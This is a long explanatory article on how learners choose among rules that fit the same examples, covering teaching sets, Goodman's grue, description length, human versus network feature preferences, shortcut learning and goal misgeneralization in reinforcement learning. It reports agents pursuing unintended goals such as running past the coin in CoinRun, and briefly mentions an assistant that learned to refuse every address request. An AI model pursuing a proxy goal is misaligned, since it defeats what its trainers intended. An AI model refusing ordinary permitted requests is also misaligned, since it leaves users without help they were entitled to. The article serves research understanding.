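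Suppose the intended rule is "red and ball", and the learner picks the rule that fits the labels with the fewest mentions of attributes. The teacher can accept a large red ball and reject a large red cube and a large blue ball. The cube rules out "red", the blue ball rules out "ball", and each of them rules out "large". No other rule with one or two mentions survives, so three labels are enough to teach "red and ball".

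Suppose a second, more cautious learner picks the rule that accepts the fewest kinds of block. From the same three labels, it learns to accept only large red balls. The teacher can teach this learner the intended rule with two labels, by accepting both the large and the small red ball. But from those two labels, the first learner couldn't choose between "red" and "ball".

| Labels | Fewest mentions | Fewest kinds accepted |
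|---|---|---|
| Large red ball in, large red cube out, large blue ball out | red and ball | red and ball and large |
| Large red ball in, small red ball in | red or ball, tied | red and ball |

In both cases the teacher has chosen well for one learner and badly for the other.

In *Think Big, Teach Small*, Jaimovitch-López, Castellano-Falcón and colleagues (2021) tried this on people and language models, using rules that turn one string of zeros and ones into another. They measured each rule's simplicity by its length in a tiny programming language, and worked out the smallest set of examples that would teach the rule to a learner that prefers short programs in that language. For the rule "print the first character", the set was one example, in which 0 becomes 0.

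Most people would see other possibilities, such as "copy the input". But copying the input takes a loop in this language, so it needs a longer program than printing one character. The example works only for a learner whose sense of what is simple matches program length in this language. On the two simplest rules, people who saw only these minimal sets got 38% of the test cases right, and the largest version of GPT-3 got 80%. (These figures leave out cases where the right output was blank.) A program-synthesis system called MH got none right. With further examples, people reached 85%, and GPT-3 and MH reached 100%. Jaimovitch-López and colleagues remark that the reference language matters a great deal when a learner sees only the minimal set.

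The extra examples helped everyone, so a teacher who doesn't know the learner's exact bias can often compensate with more labels. Those labels still have to rule out what the learner would otherwise guess, and with a large neural network the teacher can only find that out by experiment.

### A bias learned from earlier tasks

A learner could also pick up its bias from experience with related tasks. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called a general belief of this kind an overhypothesis. In the usual illustration, a hypothesis might be that all the marbles in one bag are red, while an overhypothesis might be that each bag holds marbles of a single colour.

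A learner can acquire an overhypothesis from surprisingly little evidence. Suppose it considers two possibilities equally likely: every bag holds only one colour, red or blue, or every bag holds an even mixture of both. It draws two marbles from each of five bags, and each pair matches. Under the first possibility, every pair must match. Under the second, each pair has a 1/2 chance of matching, so the chance that all five match is 1/32. After ten marbles, the learner favours single-colour bags by 32 to one. If it then draws one red marble from a sixth bag, it can be 98% sure that the next will be red too, compared with 75% if it had never seen the other bags.

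The learner can become confident about the general pattern after seeing only two marbles from any one bag, because every bag provides evidence about that pattern and the learner has just two possible patterns to choose between. Evidence about which colour a particular bag holds comes only from that bag's own marbles.

Children seem to learn something similar about names. In an experiment by Linda Smith and colleagues (2002), toddlers spent several weeks learning made-up names for objects grouped by shape. When they then chose among three new objects, they extended a learned name to the one with the same shape 88% of the time, compared with 36% for untrained children and about 33% expected by chance. With an entirely new name, the figures were 70% for trained children and 34% for untrained children, so the training had taught them something about how names work beyond the names themselves.

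Similarly, an AI system could learn from many lessons what sort of rule people usually mean. But this leaves open which overhypotheses the system should consider. In the marble example, the two possibilities were given in advance. *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models* (2026) raises the same problem for Bayesian accounts of concept learning in general, which typically explain how to weigh candidate concepts but not where they come from. The lessons can also all omit the same kind of case. If the teacher is right in every lesson, for instance, the lessons can't distinguish an honest reporter from one that simulates the teacher, as in the diamond example.

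Designers can choose a learner's training tasks deliberately. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a transformer trained only on artificial languages, a new one for each training sequence. Because no language came up twice, the network had to learn how to work out a language from a sample of it. It could then predict natural language from context, although its pretraining had contained none. People supplied the bias by choosing the family of artificial languages, which shows that this can be done for the structure of language. Doing it for human intentions would require a family of tasks that resembles what people want, including in situations no one has met yet.

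### A bias built into the network

Engineers can also change the network itself, as they did when they designed convolutional networks for images. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a very small change to a network's activation functions, the fixed curves that its units pass their inputs through. The researchers replaced the standard curves with adjustable ones, tuned them on one kind of data, then froze them and used them in new models trained from scratch. The tuned curves carried only 128 numbers from one model to the next.

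Across more than 6,000 small models, tuning the curves for a dataset improved results on all seven datasets, which included web text, computer code and school mathematics. Curves tuned on ordinary language usually carried over to other language and code. Curves tuned on mathematics did worse than the standard ones on language, and most didn't carry over from one type of mathematics question to another. When the researchers scrambled the order of the text before tuning, the curves worked very poorly, so the tuning had captured some of the data's structure.

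The bias was present before any training. In one test, Teney and colleagues left almost the whole network at its random starting values and trained only the layers that convert text to numbers and back. Accuracy on mathematics rose from 22.3% with standard curves to 39.5% with tuned ones. This is good evidence that designers can shift a network's bias a lot with a small change, at least in models of 40 to 120 million parameters. It is still unknown whether the benefit persists in much larger models.

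But the researchers had to find these curves by optimizing them on data, because nobody knows how to calculate the right design from a description of the bias. Teney and colleagues write that choosing an architecture or training method for a dataset still relies largely on trial and error. Researchers cannot precisely describe how even two standard activation functions differ in bias, and terms like "simplicity bias" are too coarse.

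Trial and error also needs a score, which here was how well a model predicted more data of the same kind. If the block sorter's shipments contain no red cubes, "red" and "red and ball" get the same score. To tune for the intended rule, the designers would need some correctly labeled red cubes, which they could simply add to the training set.

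## Whether what is simple for a network is simple for a person

If networks and people ranked rules in the same order, most of this tuning would be unnecessary. A teacher who meant "red" would not need to rule out "red cube", because "red" would also be the learner's first guess. The hopeful view of simplicity bias depends on the two rankings being roughly the same. The experiments behind it show that networks favour rules that are short in a language the researchers chose, but how short a rule is depends on the language used to express it.

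### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the classic example. An object is *grue* if it is green and someone observes it before a chosen future date, such as 1 January 2036, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald examined so far fits both the rule that all emeralds are green and the rule that all emeralds are grue. The rules disagree only about emeralds that nobody sees until 2036 or later, which should be green by the first rule and blue by the second, so nobody can yet produce an example that distinguishes them.

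Goodman argued that whether grue seems a contrived, two-part property depends on which words you start with. *Bleen* means blue if observed before 2036 and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before 2036, otherwise bleen", which looks just as contrived.

Goodman's own answer was entrenchment. People have used "green" successfully in many predictions and have never used "grue", so they go on using "green". The philosopher W. V. Quine appealed instead to an innate sense of similarity. Two green emeralds look alike to us, and natural selection would have favoured ancestors whose sense of similarity led to good predictions. People also share roughly the same sense, which is why a child can learn a word from a few examples that someone points to.

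Both answers explain why people agree with one another, but they give no reason to expect a network that starts from random weights to agree with them, since it has no history of successful predictions and no ancestors.

The philosopher Richard Swinburne pointed out that you can tell an emerald is green by looking at it, but you also need the date to tell whether it is grue. An image classifier that receives pixels but no date can't learn grue. However, it receives the pixels as a grid of numbers, and some rules that look contrived to a person may be easy to compute from those numbers.

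### What a constant of 100 bits can do

People who use description length as a general measure of simplicity often defend it with the invariance theorem. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of a program, so it depends on the programming language. But for any two general-purpose languages, there is a constant C such that, for every x,

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| < C.

The bound holds because an emulator for the second language can be written in the first. Any program in the second language runs in the first if it is bundled with the emulator, so K₁ exceeds K₂ by at most slightly more than the emulator's length. An emulator for the first language, written in the second, gives the other half of the bound.

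Endress (2023), in *In defense of epicycles*, calls it misleading to conclude from this that the choice of language doesn't matter. The theorem limits how much each length can change from one language to another, but the order of two lengths can still change. For example, a program that multiplies can be as short as one that adds if the language has both operations built in, but it is longer if the language has only addition, because it has to define multiplication first.

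Suppose C is 100 bits. That is small, since 100 bits is about twelve characters of ordinary computer text and most emulators are far longer. The theorem still allows these lengths:

| Rule | Language 1 | Language 2 |
|---|---|---|
| red | 40 bits | 120 bits |
| red and ball | 70 bits | 60 bits |

Language 2 might have a single short word for red balls and no word for red. A simplicity prior makes "red" 2³⁰ (about a billion) times as probable as "red and ball" in language 1, but makes "red and ball" 2⁶⁰ (about a billion billion) times as probable as "red" in language 2. As with the address requests, more examples on which the rules agree would not change either ratio.

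The constant does become negligible for lengths in the millions of bits, or when there are enough examples that distinguish the two rules. If each rule assigns its own answers a probability of 99%, each labelled red cube adds about 6.6 bits to the wrong rule's total, so ten red cubes outweigh the 60-bit gap. But the teacher left those examples out. The simplicity bound for randomly chosen networks has the same limitation, because it also measures complexity relative to a language. Researchers therefore have to measure what is simple for people and for networks, because the theorem doesn't determine it.

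### The rules people find easy

The best-known measurements for people come from the psychologist Jacob Feldman, in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000). Feldman's 215 participants looked at cartoon amoebas whose nuclei varied in features such as shape, size and shading. They saw which amoebas belonged to a made-up species and which didn't for 10 to 20 seconds, then sorted all the amoebas from memory. Membership in a species followed one of 41 logically different types of rule, and Feldman measured each type's complexity by counting how many times features appear in its shortest formula. The block learner used the same count to weight its rules.

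Accuracy fell as a rule's shortest formula got longer. The pattern is clearest in six types of rule that psychologists had ranked by difficulty in 1961, each covering four of eight objects. The easiest type uses a single feature, such as "red". The next easiest, such as "red balls and blue cubes", takes four mentions of features. Three types with six mentions follow, roughly tied, and the hardest takes ten.

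Formula length and whether the species was the smaller or larger group together explained about half the variation in accuracy across all the types. People find "red and ball" easier than "red or ball", for instance, although both formulas mention two features. Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, called the result important but limited to a restricted kind of rule. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, then found that description length also accounted well for how people learned a wide range of regular and irregular categories in two dimensions.

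These lengths depend on which features count as basic. Suppose a block is "matched" if it is a red ball or a blue cube. In a language with words for colour and matching but none for shape, "matched" takes one mention and "ball" takes four: "red and matched, or blue and unmatched". In a language with words for colour and shape, the lengths are reversed, as they were for green and grue. People find "ball" much easier, so we can infer that shape is basic for them and matching isn't. Feldman could use formula length to predict difficulty because the formulas used features that people already notice.

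The number game in Joshua Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* involves a similar assumption. Eight people saw a few numbers chosen at random from the numbers up to 100 that a hidden rule accepts, then judged whether the rule would accept others. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated acceptance as close to certain or close to impossible for nearly every number, depending on whether it was a power of two.

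Tenenbaum explains this with the size principle, the same reasoning that made three balls in a row favour "red and ball" over "red". If a rule accepts |h| numbers, the probability of drawing any particular n examples from it at random is (1/|h|)ⁿ. "Powers of two" accepts six numbers (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64), so the chance of these four examples is 1/6⁴, or 1 in 1,296. "Even numbers" accepts 50, so the chance is 1/50⁴, or 1 in 6,250,000. The four examples favour "powers of two" by about 4,800 to one. The first example alone favoured it by only about eight to one, and people were still unsure at that point.

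But the rule "powers of two except 4 and 32" accepts only four numbers, so the chance of the examples under it is 1 in 256, about five times their chance under "powers of two". People ignore this odd rule anyway. If these were the only two candidates, a learner would have to favour "powers of two" by about 96 to one before seeing the examples to end up 95% sure that the rule accepts 32.

Tenenbaum's model gives the same answer as people because its 5,083 candidate rules include primes, multiples, powers and ranges of numbers but no such list of exceptions. Its predictions fit people's judgements closely (R² = 0.91). However, Tenenbaum supplied the preference against rules with such exceptions by choosing psychologically plausible candidates.

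### Simple, or just easy to process

Endress, a psychologist, argues that people prefer a simple rule only when it is also easy for them to process, so they have no real preference for simplicity itself. People notice symmetry in a figure more easily than they notice two copies of one shape side by side, although producing a mirror image takes an extra step. Animals readily learn to associate a taste with sickness, or a sound with pain, but have great difficulty associating a taste with pain, even though the formal operation is the same in each case.

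No single measure of formula length can explain why the same repetition pattern is easy to learn in some sequences and nearly impossible in others. Seven-month-old babies who hear "ledidi" and "wijeje" recognise the pattern in "bapopo". Adults learn such patterns when the vowels carry them but fail when the consonants do, while rats learn both equally well. Adults also fail to notice the pattern in sequences like noun-noun-verb, though they can learn other rules about nouns and verbs.

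Endress is less convincing about the size principle. In one experiment, people who saw one Dalmatian labelled "fep" took the word to mean "dog", but after three Dalmatians they took it to mean "Dalmatian". Endress doubts that learners know how many dogs there are, and suggests that three Dalmatians in a row simply surprise anyone who thinks the word means "dog". But that surprise looks like a rough version of the size-principle calculation he rejects.

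His examples limit Feldman's result more than they contradict it. Within a set of features that people handle easily, shorter rules are usually easier. Which features those are depends on people's eyes, ears and memory, and nobody can yet derive them from a formula. A network has different machinery, so it could have an equally strong simplicity bias and still rank many rules differently than people do.

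### People and networks on the same lessons

Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, compared people and networks directly. They asked 207 people to sort cartoon bugs, which varied in wings, antennae and body pattern, into good and bad. One feature gave the right answer for six of the eight kinds of bug, and the other two kinds were exceptions. With blocks, a similar rule would be "red, except that the large red ball is out and the large blue ball is in". Stating that full rule takes six mentions of a feature, compared with one for "red" alone.

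Each person did 240 trials and was told the right answer after each one. For every person, the researchers trained a small network on the same sequence. A quarter of the trials in every sequence were exceptions. Some sequences mixed them in evenly, while others started with none and added more over time, or started with many and phased them out.

Both kinds of learner found the simple rule first. With evenly mixed examples, people got only 44% of the exceptions right in the first 48 trials, which is worse than guessing, because many were applying the simple rule to them. All 63 networks in this group also fell below chance on the exceptions at some point in the first half of training. The researchers worked out which strategy best described each learner's final answers:

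| Exceptions in training | People: simple rule only | Networks: simple rule only | People: full rule | Networks: full rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly mixed | 30% | 40% | 44% | 41% |
| Gradually added | 22% | 19% | 65% | 51% |
| Gradually phased out | 57% | 58% | 19% | 29% |

Some of this resemblance is built in, because the researchers chose the networks' learning rate, noise level and rate of random lapses to match people's average accuracy. Their second experiment is better evidence, since it kept the learning rate and noise level from the first. In it, 1,027 people first learned to sort different bugs by either one feature or a combination of two. Adding exceptions gradually then helped more after the one-feature lessons, raising the share of people who ended with the full rule from 42% to 79%, compared with 51% to 73% after the two-feature lessons. The networks' accuracy on exceptions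 also rose more after one-feature lessons, by 5.1 percentage points compared with 1.8 after two-feature ones.

The main limitation is that people saw drawings, while each network got three numbers, one each for the wings, the antennae and the body pattern. The researchers had already translated the bugs into features that people use. The study is good evidence that people and networks rank rules similarly once they share a set of features, but it doesn't show that a network would find those features in a picture.

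A shared bias does not always help the teacher either. Thirty percent of the people in the evenly mixed group finished with the simple rule after seeing 60 exceptions. A teacher who already knows the exceptions intends the full rule, but a learner with exactly the same bias as a person can still miss it, like the assistant that learned to refuse every request for an address.

### Shape and texture

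Image classifiers have to find their own features. In an ordinary photo of a cat, both the outline and the fur indicate a cat, so a network can fit the labels using either. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the outline of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. People went by shape about 95% of the time, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), while standard networks such as ResNet-50 went by texture on 70–80% of trials. The result became the standard example of networks and people learning different rules from the same labels.

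Later work has weakened it. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out that the texture often filled the background as well as the object, which gave networks more of it to use. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams* reports that removing the background texture raised ordinary networks' shape scores by as much as special training on altered pictures had.

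Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut pictures into squares and shuffled the squares, smoothed away fine texture, or removed the colour. They tested twenty people and twelve networks. The figures below give accuracy on the altered pictures as a percentage of the same person's or network's accuracy on the originals.

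| Viewer | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| CLIP | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The older network did badly mainly when the shuffling broke up small parts of objects, so it seems to have depended more on local shape than on texture. The same architecture with modern training came much closer to human performance, and CLIP, which was trained to match pictures to captions, came closest. This is encouraging, but a network and a person can lose the same accuracy and still make different mistakes, and the test doesn't show whether either would rely on shape or texture when the two conflict.

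In the most recent re-measurement, *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with better pictures. They found that people often couldn't recognise the textures in Geirhos's pictures and disagreed about what they showed. The team made separate pictures of pure shapes and pure textures, checked them with 88 people, and measured how highly a network ranked the right label for each. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the old test and 0.49 on the new one. OpenCLIP and DINOv2, two families of models with much larger training sets, preferred shape.

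Showing the cues separately makes the pictures clearer, but it changes what the test measures. A network might recognise both a bear's outline and a clock's surface when each is shown alone, and still go by the surface when the two appear together. The next step is to control the training data too, so that both features predict the labels equally well. These models also predate systems that combine images with conversation, so the results may not apply to those newer systems.

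Training affects which cue a network uses. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) found that models that learn to generate images lean much more towards shape than traditional classifiers, though results varied a lot between objects. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that training networks in a way that imitates human visual development shifts them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on satellite images more on texture. If the ranking of features changes this much with the training data, networks may have no single ordering to compare with the human one.

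### Shading instead of detail

In some tasks, the teacher wants the network to use fine texture. A pathologist who labels slides of bowel tissue looks at how the cells are arranged, and someone who sorts fabrics looks at the weave. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that networks trained on such pictures based most of their decisions on much coarser features.

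The researchers broke each picture into patterns that vary at different rates. The slowest, or lowest-frequency, patterns capture things like shading and camera effects, while the fastest capture fine detail. They removed one band of these patterns at a time from the test pictures and recorded how much the network's accuracy fell. On tissue, fabric and ground surfaces, most of the loss came from removing a few of the slowest patterns.

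They then removed the slowest patterns from all the pictures and trained new networks. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures rose by up to 10%, so the fine detail had been more useful than the slow patterns. On pictures with light artificial fog, which mainly disturbs the slow patterns, accuracy rose by up to 40%.

Here the network learned features that did worse even on new pictures from the same source, unlike in cases where the intended rule and its rival fit the examples equally well. These networks also relied on smooth variation and made little use of fine texture, the reverse of the preference for texture usually reported.

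Larger pretrained models gave mixed results. DINOv2 still improved slightly when the researchers removed the slow patterns, but the much larger DINOv3 did not. CLIP's accuracy dropped sharply without them. CLIP had come closest to people in the shuffling test, so a network can resemble people on one measure and still rely on features that a pathologist would probably ignore. But Şirin and colleagues didn't test people, and an untrained person might also sort tissue slides by their overall shade.

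### What agreement would look like

For a teacher's purposes, people and networks rank rules by simplicity in the same way if people's choices between rules predict the network's choices. Researchers could test this with a few hundred sets of labelled pictures, each set consistent with two rules. People and networks would learn from the same sets, then label new pictures on which the two rules give different answers. Suppose two people pick the same rule for 90% of the sets. If a network agreed with people about as often, on sets its developers hadn't used for tuning, a teacher could rely on it roughly as much as on another person. If it agreed on only half the sets, people's sense of what is simple wouldn't help a teacher predict which rule the network would pick.

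The learners should start from the pictures rather than from features researchers have already picked out. Some sets should also include rules whose formula length doesn't match how easy people find them. For example, a figure could be both symmetrical and part of a larger pattern of copies, so that either property explains the labels. If a network regularly chose the copying rule where people chose symmetry, its simplicity bias would differ from the human one.

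Choosing the rival rules is the harder problem. People would write most of the sets and would tend to leave out rules that don't occur to them, such as one based on faint shading in a tissue slide. Researchers could look for these rules by training networks on the sets and searching for new pictures that networks and people label differently. If a thorough search turned up few disagreements, that would be much better evidence than agreement on rivals that people had thought of in advance.

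## Which rule trained networks follow when several fit

When a network learns from examples that fit two rules and then clearly follows one of them, some bias determined which one. Showing that the bias was toward simplicity also requires a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on the result, because otherwise "simple" would just mean whichever rule the network learned. Few of the experiments have such a measure. All but the last experiment used networks that started from random weights, so pretraining on human text didn't affect their results.

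### Digits stacked on vehicles

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) uses pictures with a handwritten digit in the top half and a small photo in the bottom half. Every picture in one class had a zero above a car, and every picture in the other had a one above a truck. The 50,000 training pictures therefore fit two rules equally well, one about digits and one about vehicles. They included no examples that would distinguish the rules, such as a zero above a truck.

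The researchers trained four standard image networks, and all reached 100% accuracy. They then shuffled one half of each test picture at a time among the pictures, so that it no longer matched the label. Shuffling the vehicles made essentially no difference to the networks' accuracy or confidence, but shuffling the digits left their accuracy no better than chance. The networks could have used the vehicles, since one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy from the vehicles alone.

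This doesn't quite establish a preference for simplicity. The digits were also the more accurate feature, so a learner that always picked the most accurate feature would have chosen them too.

Shah and colleagues dealt with this by using artificial data, where they could define simplicity exactly. Each example was a list of 50 numbers, each of which is a feature. For a "linear" feature, one class lies above zero and the other below, so one cut separates them. For a "slab" feature, the two classes alternate in bands along the number line, and separating seven bands takes six cuts. A feature that needs fewer cuts is simpler, regardless of what a network does with it.

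The researchers then made the simple feature unreliable. The linear number carried no information about the label in 10% of examples, so a rule based on it could be right at most 95% of the time. Each of the other 49 numbers had seven bands and predicted the label perfectly. Networks of six sizes still relied on the linear number alone. They got 94% to 95% of new examples right, but only about 50% when the researchers shuffled the linear number. When the researchers removed that number from the data, the same networks reached 100% with the same number of examples.

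This is a preference for simplicity in the strict sense, because the networks used the simple feature over more accurate ones that they were able to learn. They got between 98.4% and 99.9% of their training examples right, which is more than they could have using the linear number alone. They had presumably memorised many of the exceptions, like the assistant that learned "refuse every request" plus a list of special cases.

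Two common remedies, combining the predictions of several networks and training on inputs altered to cause mistakes, failed to make the networks use the complex features. For a simplified version of the data, the researchers also proved that a network with one hidden layer comes to depend almost entirely on the linear feature. But they designed all these datasets to contain one very simple feature among much harder ones. It is harder to say how extreme the preference is in ordinary photos, because nobody can count the cuts for features like an animal's outline or fur.

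### Getting a network to use the vehicles

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, returned to the stacked pictures and tried to get a small network to use the vehicles without hinting that they mattered. The method relies on each layer amplifying some patterns in its input much more than others. Yunis treats the most amplified patterns, or "directions", as the features the network depends on.

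1. Train a network normally.
2. For each layer, record the three input directions that it amplifies most.
3. Start again from new random weights, and remove any part of each weight change that lies along a recorded direction.
4. Add the new network's top three directions to the list and repeat.

To test each network, Yunis replaced either the digit or the vehicle in each picture with one from the other class and left the label unchanged. In the first rounds, swapping the digits made the network wrong on nearly every picture, and swapping the vehicles had no effect. In later rounds, the networks had come to rely mostly on the vehicles. Swapping the vehicles caused errors on more than 70% of pictures, while swapping the digits caused errors on fewer than half.

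But they made more mistakes on ordinary test pictures, although the networks in every round fitted the training pictures almost perfectly. The first recorded directions looked like a zero and a one, and later ones captured finer and finer curves. This suggests that the mistakes increased because the networks began using the vehicles only after the method had blocked most of what distinguishes the digits. The gain in knowledge about vehicles was also modest. A simple classifier that read the networks' middle layers told cars from trucks 65.1% of the time for five early networks and 69.3% for five late ones.

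Yunis tried two alternatives, and neither got the network to use the vehicles. One was Muon, an optimizer that puts more emphasis on a layer's weaker directions. The other treated each layer's weights as one long list of numbers and kept new changes at right angles to old ones. A network can easily meet that constraint without learning anything new, because a list that long has an enormous number of directions at right angles to any given one.

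The original method did not carry over to larger image networks. When Yunis combined the features of several networks and tested them on a new set of images, networks from successive rounds reached 30.4% accuracy, compared with 29.8% for networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Yunis suspects that each round relearned the same features in a rearranged form. Penalizing networks for representing images in similar ways raised accuracy to 35.7%, but the same penalty didn't help small language models.

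Blocking the first rule produces a set of networks that follow different rules, but it doesn't favour the intended one. If the teacher meant the digits, the first network was right and the later ones were worse. A teacher could look for pictures on which the networks disagree and label a few of them. The learner that asks questions could also use this method to find the second rule it needs before it can ask a useful question, at least when a picture contains just two obvious things to look at.

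### Digit shape, colour and watermark

The networks trained on unreliable linear numbers never stopped using the simple feature. Under the trade-off between description length and fit, a network should stop using it once there are enough examples. Marty and colleagues tested this with images of handwritten digits, labelled by whether the digit is at least five. The images had three useful features.

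The first cue was the digit's shape. The second was its colour, red or green, which followed one of two codes. In one code red meant "five or more", and in the other it meant "less than five". The third was a watermark, a pattern of dots down the right-hand edge that showed which code applied. There were 100 watermark patterns, and a network had to memorise them to decode the colour.

The researchers ran two main tests. The percentages are the best accuracy that each feature allows.

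| | Colour alone | Digit shape | Colour and watermark | Change as training data increased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 75% | 100% | no watermark | from colour to shape |
| Second test | 50% | 85% | 100% | from shape to colour and watermark |

In the first test, the first colour code applied to three-quarters of the images. Networks trained on little data went by colour, and those trained on more data went by shape. More data helped because shape still works if the colour code changes.

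In the second test, the two codes were equally common, so colour was useless without the watermark. The researchers also gave 15% of the images the wrong label and coloured the digit to match that label. Networks relied most on shape at intermediate amounts of data. With more data, they relied on the watermark and colour together, which predicted every training label, including the wrong ones. The extra data made them worse on images with new watermarks, because a network that uses memorised watermarks to interpret colour can't interpret it when the watermark is unfamiliar.

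Marty and colleagues predicted when these switches would happen. They first trained networks on images in which only one feature predicted the label. To estimate that feature's description length, they added up the networks' errors on new images before the networks had learned it. A feature that a network learns from a few images gets a short length. They then calculated how much data should make a network switch features, and compared this with the amount at which trained networks switched.

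The predicted and observed points correlated at 0.976 across all versions of the task. As predicted, making colour less reliable brought the first switch forward, and adding more watermark patterns delayed the second.

This is the best quantitative evidence that simplicity decides which rule a network follows, but "simple" here means "quick for this kind of network to learn". Researchers can predict which of several features a network will use from how quickly it learns each one alone, but this doesn't show that people would find the same features simple. The theory may also explain why the networks with the unreliable linear number did not switch. That number allowed 95% accuracy, compared with 75% for colour, so the switch would come later.

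The networks had only two hidden layers, and the images were 32 by 32 pixels. Measuring a description length requires training a new network for each of many amounts of data, which would take far too much compute for a large model. The researchers also had to know the three features beforehand. They suggest that limiting the training data can keep a network following the reliable rule, but developers who don't know about the watermark can't tell where to set the limit.

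### The agent that ran past the coin

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions and receives rewards, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The rewards serve as labels, and an agent can earn the same rewards throughout training by pursuing either of two different goals.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with a video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only when it reaches a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past it to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended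 goal.

The agent's score can overstate how well it learned the intended goal. In a similar experiment in *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent was mostly picking up coins that happened to lie in its path, and its small advantage may just reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

"Go right" and "go to the wall" would both explain what the agent did. Langosco and colleagues separated them by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right. The agent also had a "critic", a component that estimates future reward and guides training. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and the presence of a coin there made no noticeable difference. The same training had produced "go right" in the agent's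 behaviour and "go to the wall" in its critic.

Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of training levels made the agent far less likely to miss it. A few distinguishing examples were therefore enough to overcome the agent's bias.

The CoinRun experiment shows that some preference decided which rule the agent followed, but not that the preference was for simplicity, as is often assumed. "Go right" does seem easier to learn than "find the coin", but the researchers didn't measure how simple either rule was for the network. Their maze experiment also shows only that there was some preference. They rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, and when they then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. It isn't obvious that "yellow" is a simpler rule than "diagonal line".

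### Shields after the monsters are gone

In CoinRun's original training levels, nothing distinguished the two goals. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a case where some of the training evidence did. An agent on a grid gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster on contact. Shields earn no points, so the best strategy is to collect them while monsters are around and then concentrate on apples.

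The researchers trained one agent in 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present. When they then let it play for 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, so it missed apples. An agent trained in 100-step episodes, which sometimes ran out of monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained in 200-step episodes.

The first agent had received points for apples and never for shields, so its experience somewhat favoured the intended goal. Its behaviour fell between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters". A simplicity bias could explain this result, because "always prefer shields" is the shorter rule. But an agent could also form a strong habit of collecting shields without any preference for short rules, because shields were useful at nearly every step of training.

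### Goals left over from earlier training

In a much larger experiment, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents relied more on shape than colour, the opposite of what the yellow gem suggests. They rewarded agents for reaching an object in a maze, using 12 objects that combined three colours and four shapes. They trained 12 agents on one object each, and another 96 on one object followed by a second training stage that could use a different one.

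They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects, testing 276 pairs 100 times each. Agents tended to choose the object that matched their training object in shape rather than colour. Of the shapes and colours, crosses influenced their choices most and black least. Together, the two studies suggest that agents have no fixed ranking of colour and shape. Their results don't contradict each other, because they used different objects and mazes. Image classifiers' reliance on texture and shape also varies with their training.

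The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, then tested the scores on pairs of objects they hadn't used to calculate them. In 89.73% of these pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Training hadn't required this consistency, because the agents had seen only one object at a time.

Earlier goals also affected later ones. Agents continued to value features of their first object after the second stage, even if the second object lacked them. Suppose an agent learns to reach a red cross and then a red ring. It comes to value red more strongly, but it values rings much less than it would if the first object hadn't been red. Following red already leads it to the reward, so it learns less about the ring shape. Reversing the two stages could therefore greatly change the agent's final preferences.

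This kind of bias depends on the agent's history as well as on how simple each feature is, and it is fairly predictable. Brown and Young built a small model that represents an agent's goals with a few numbers and simulates how each training stage changes them. The model predicted the agents' choices well, even for kinds of training sequence it hadn't been fitted to. That supports Davis's view that training follows regular principles, at least in small mazes.

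### Training on the levels where an agent does worst

In CoinRun, moving the coin in two per cent of training levels was enough, but a person had to think of moving it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a way for the training process to find such levels by itself.

A mouse is looking for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner of a maze. The intended goal is to reach the cheese, and the rival goal is to reach the corner. The total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1. A level is distinguishing if a mouse could score perfectly on the rival goal and still fall well short on the intended one.

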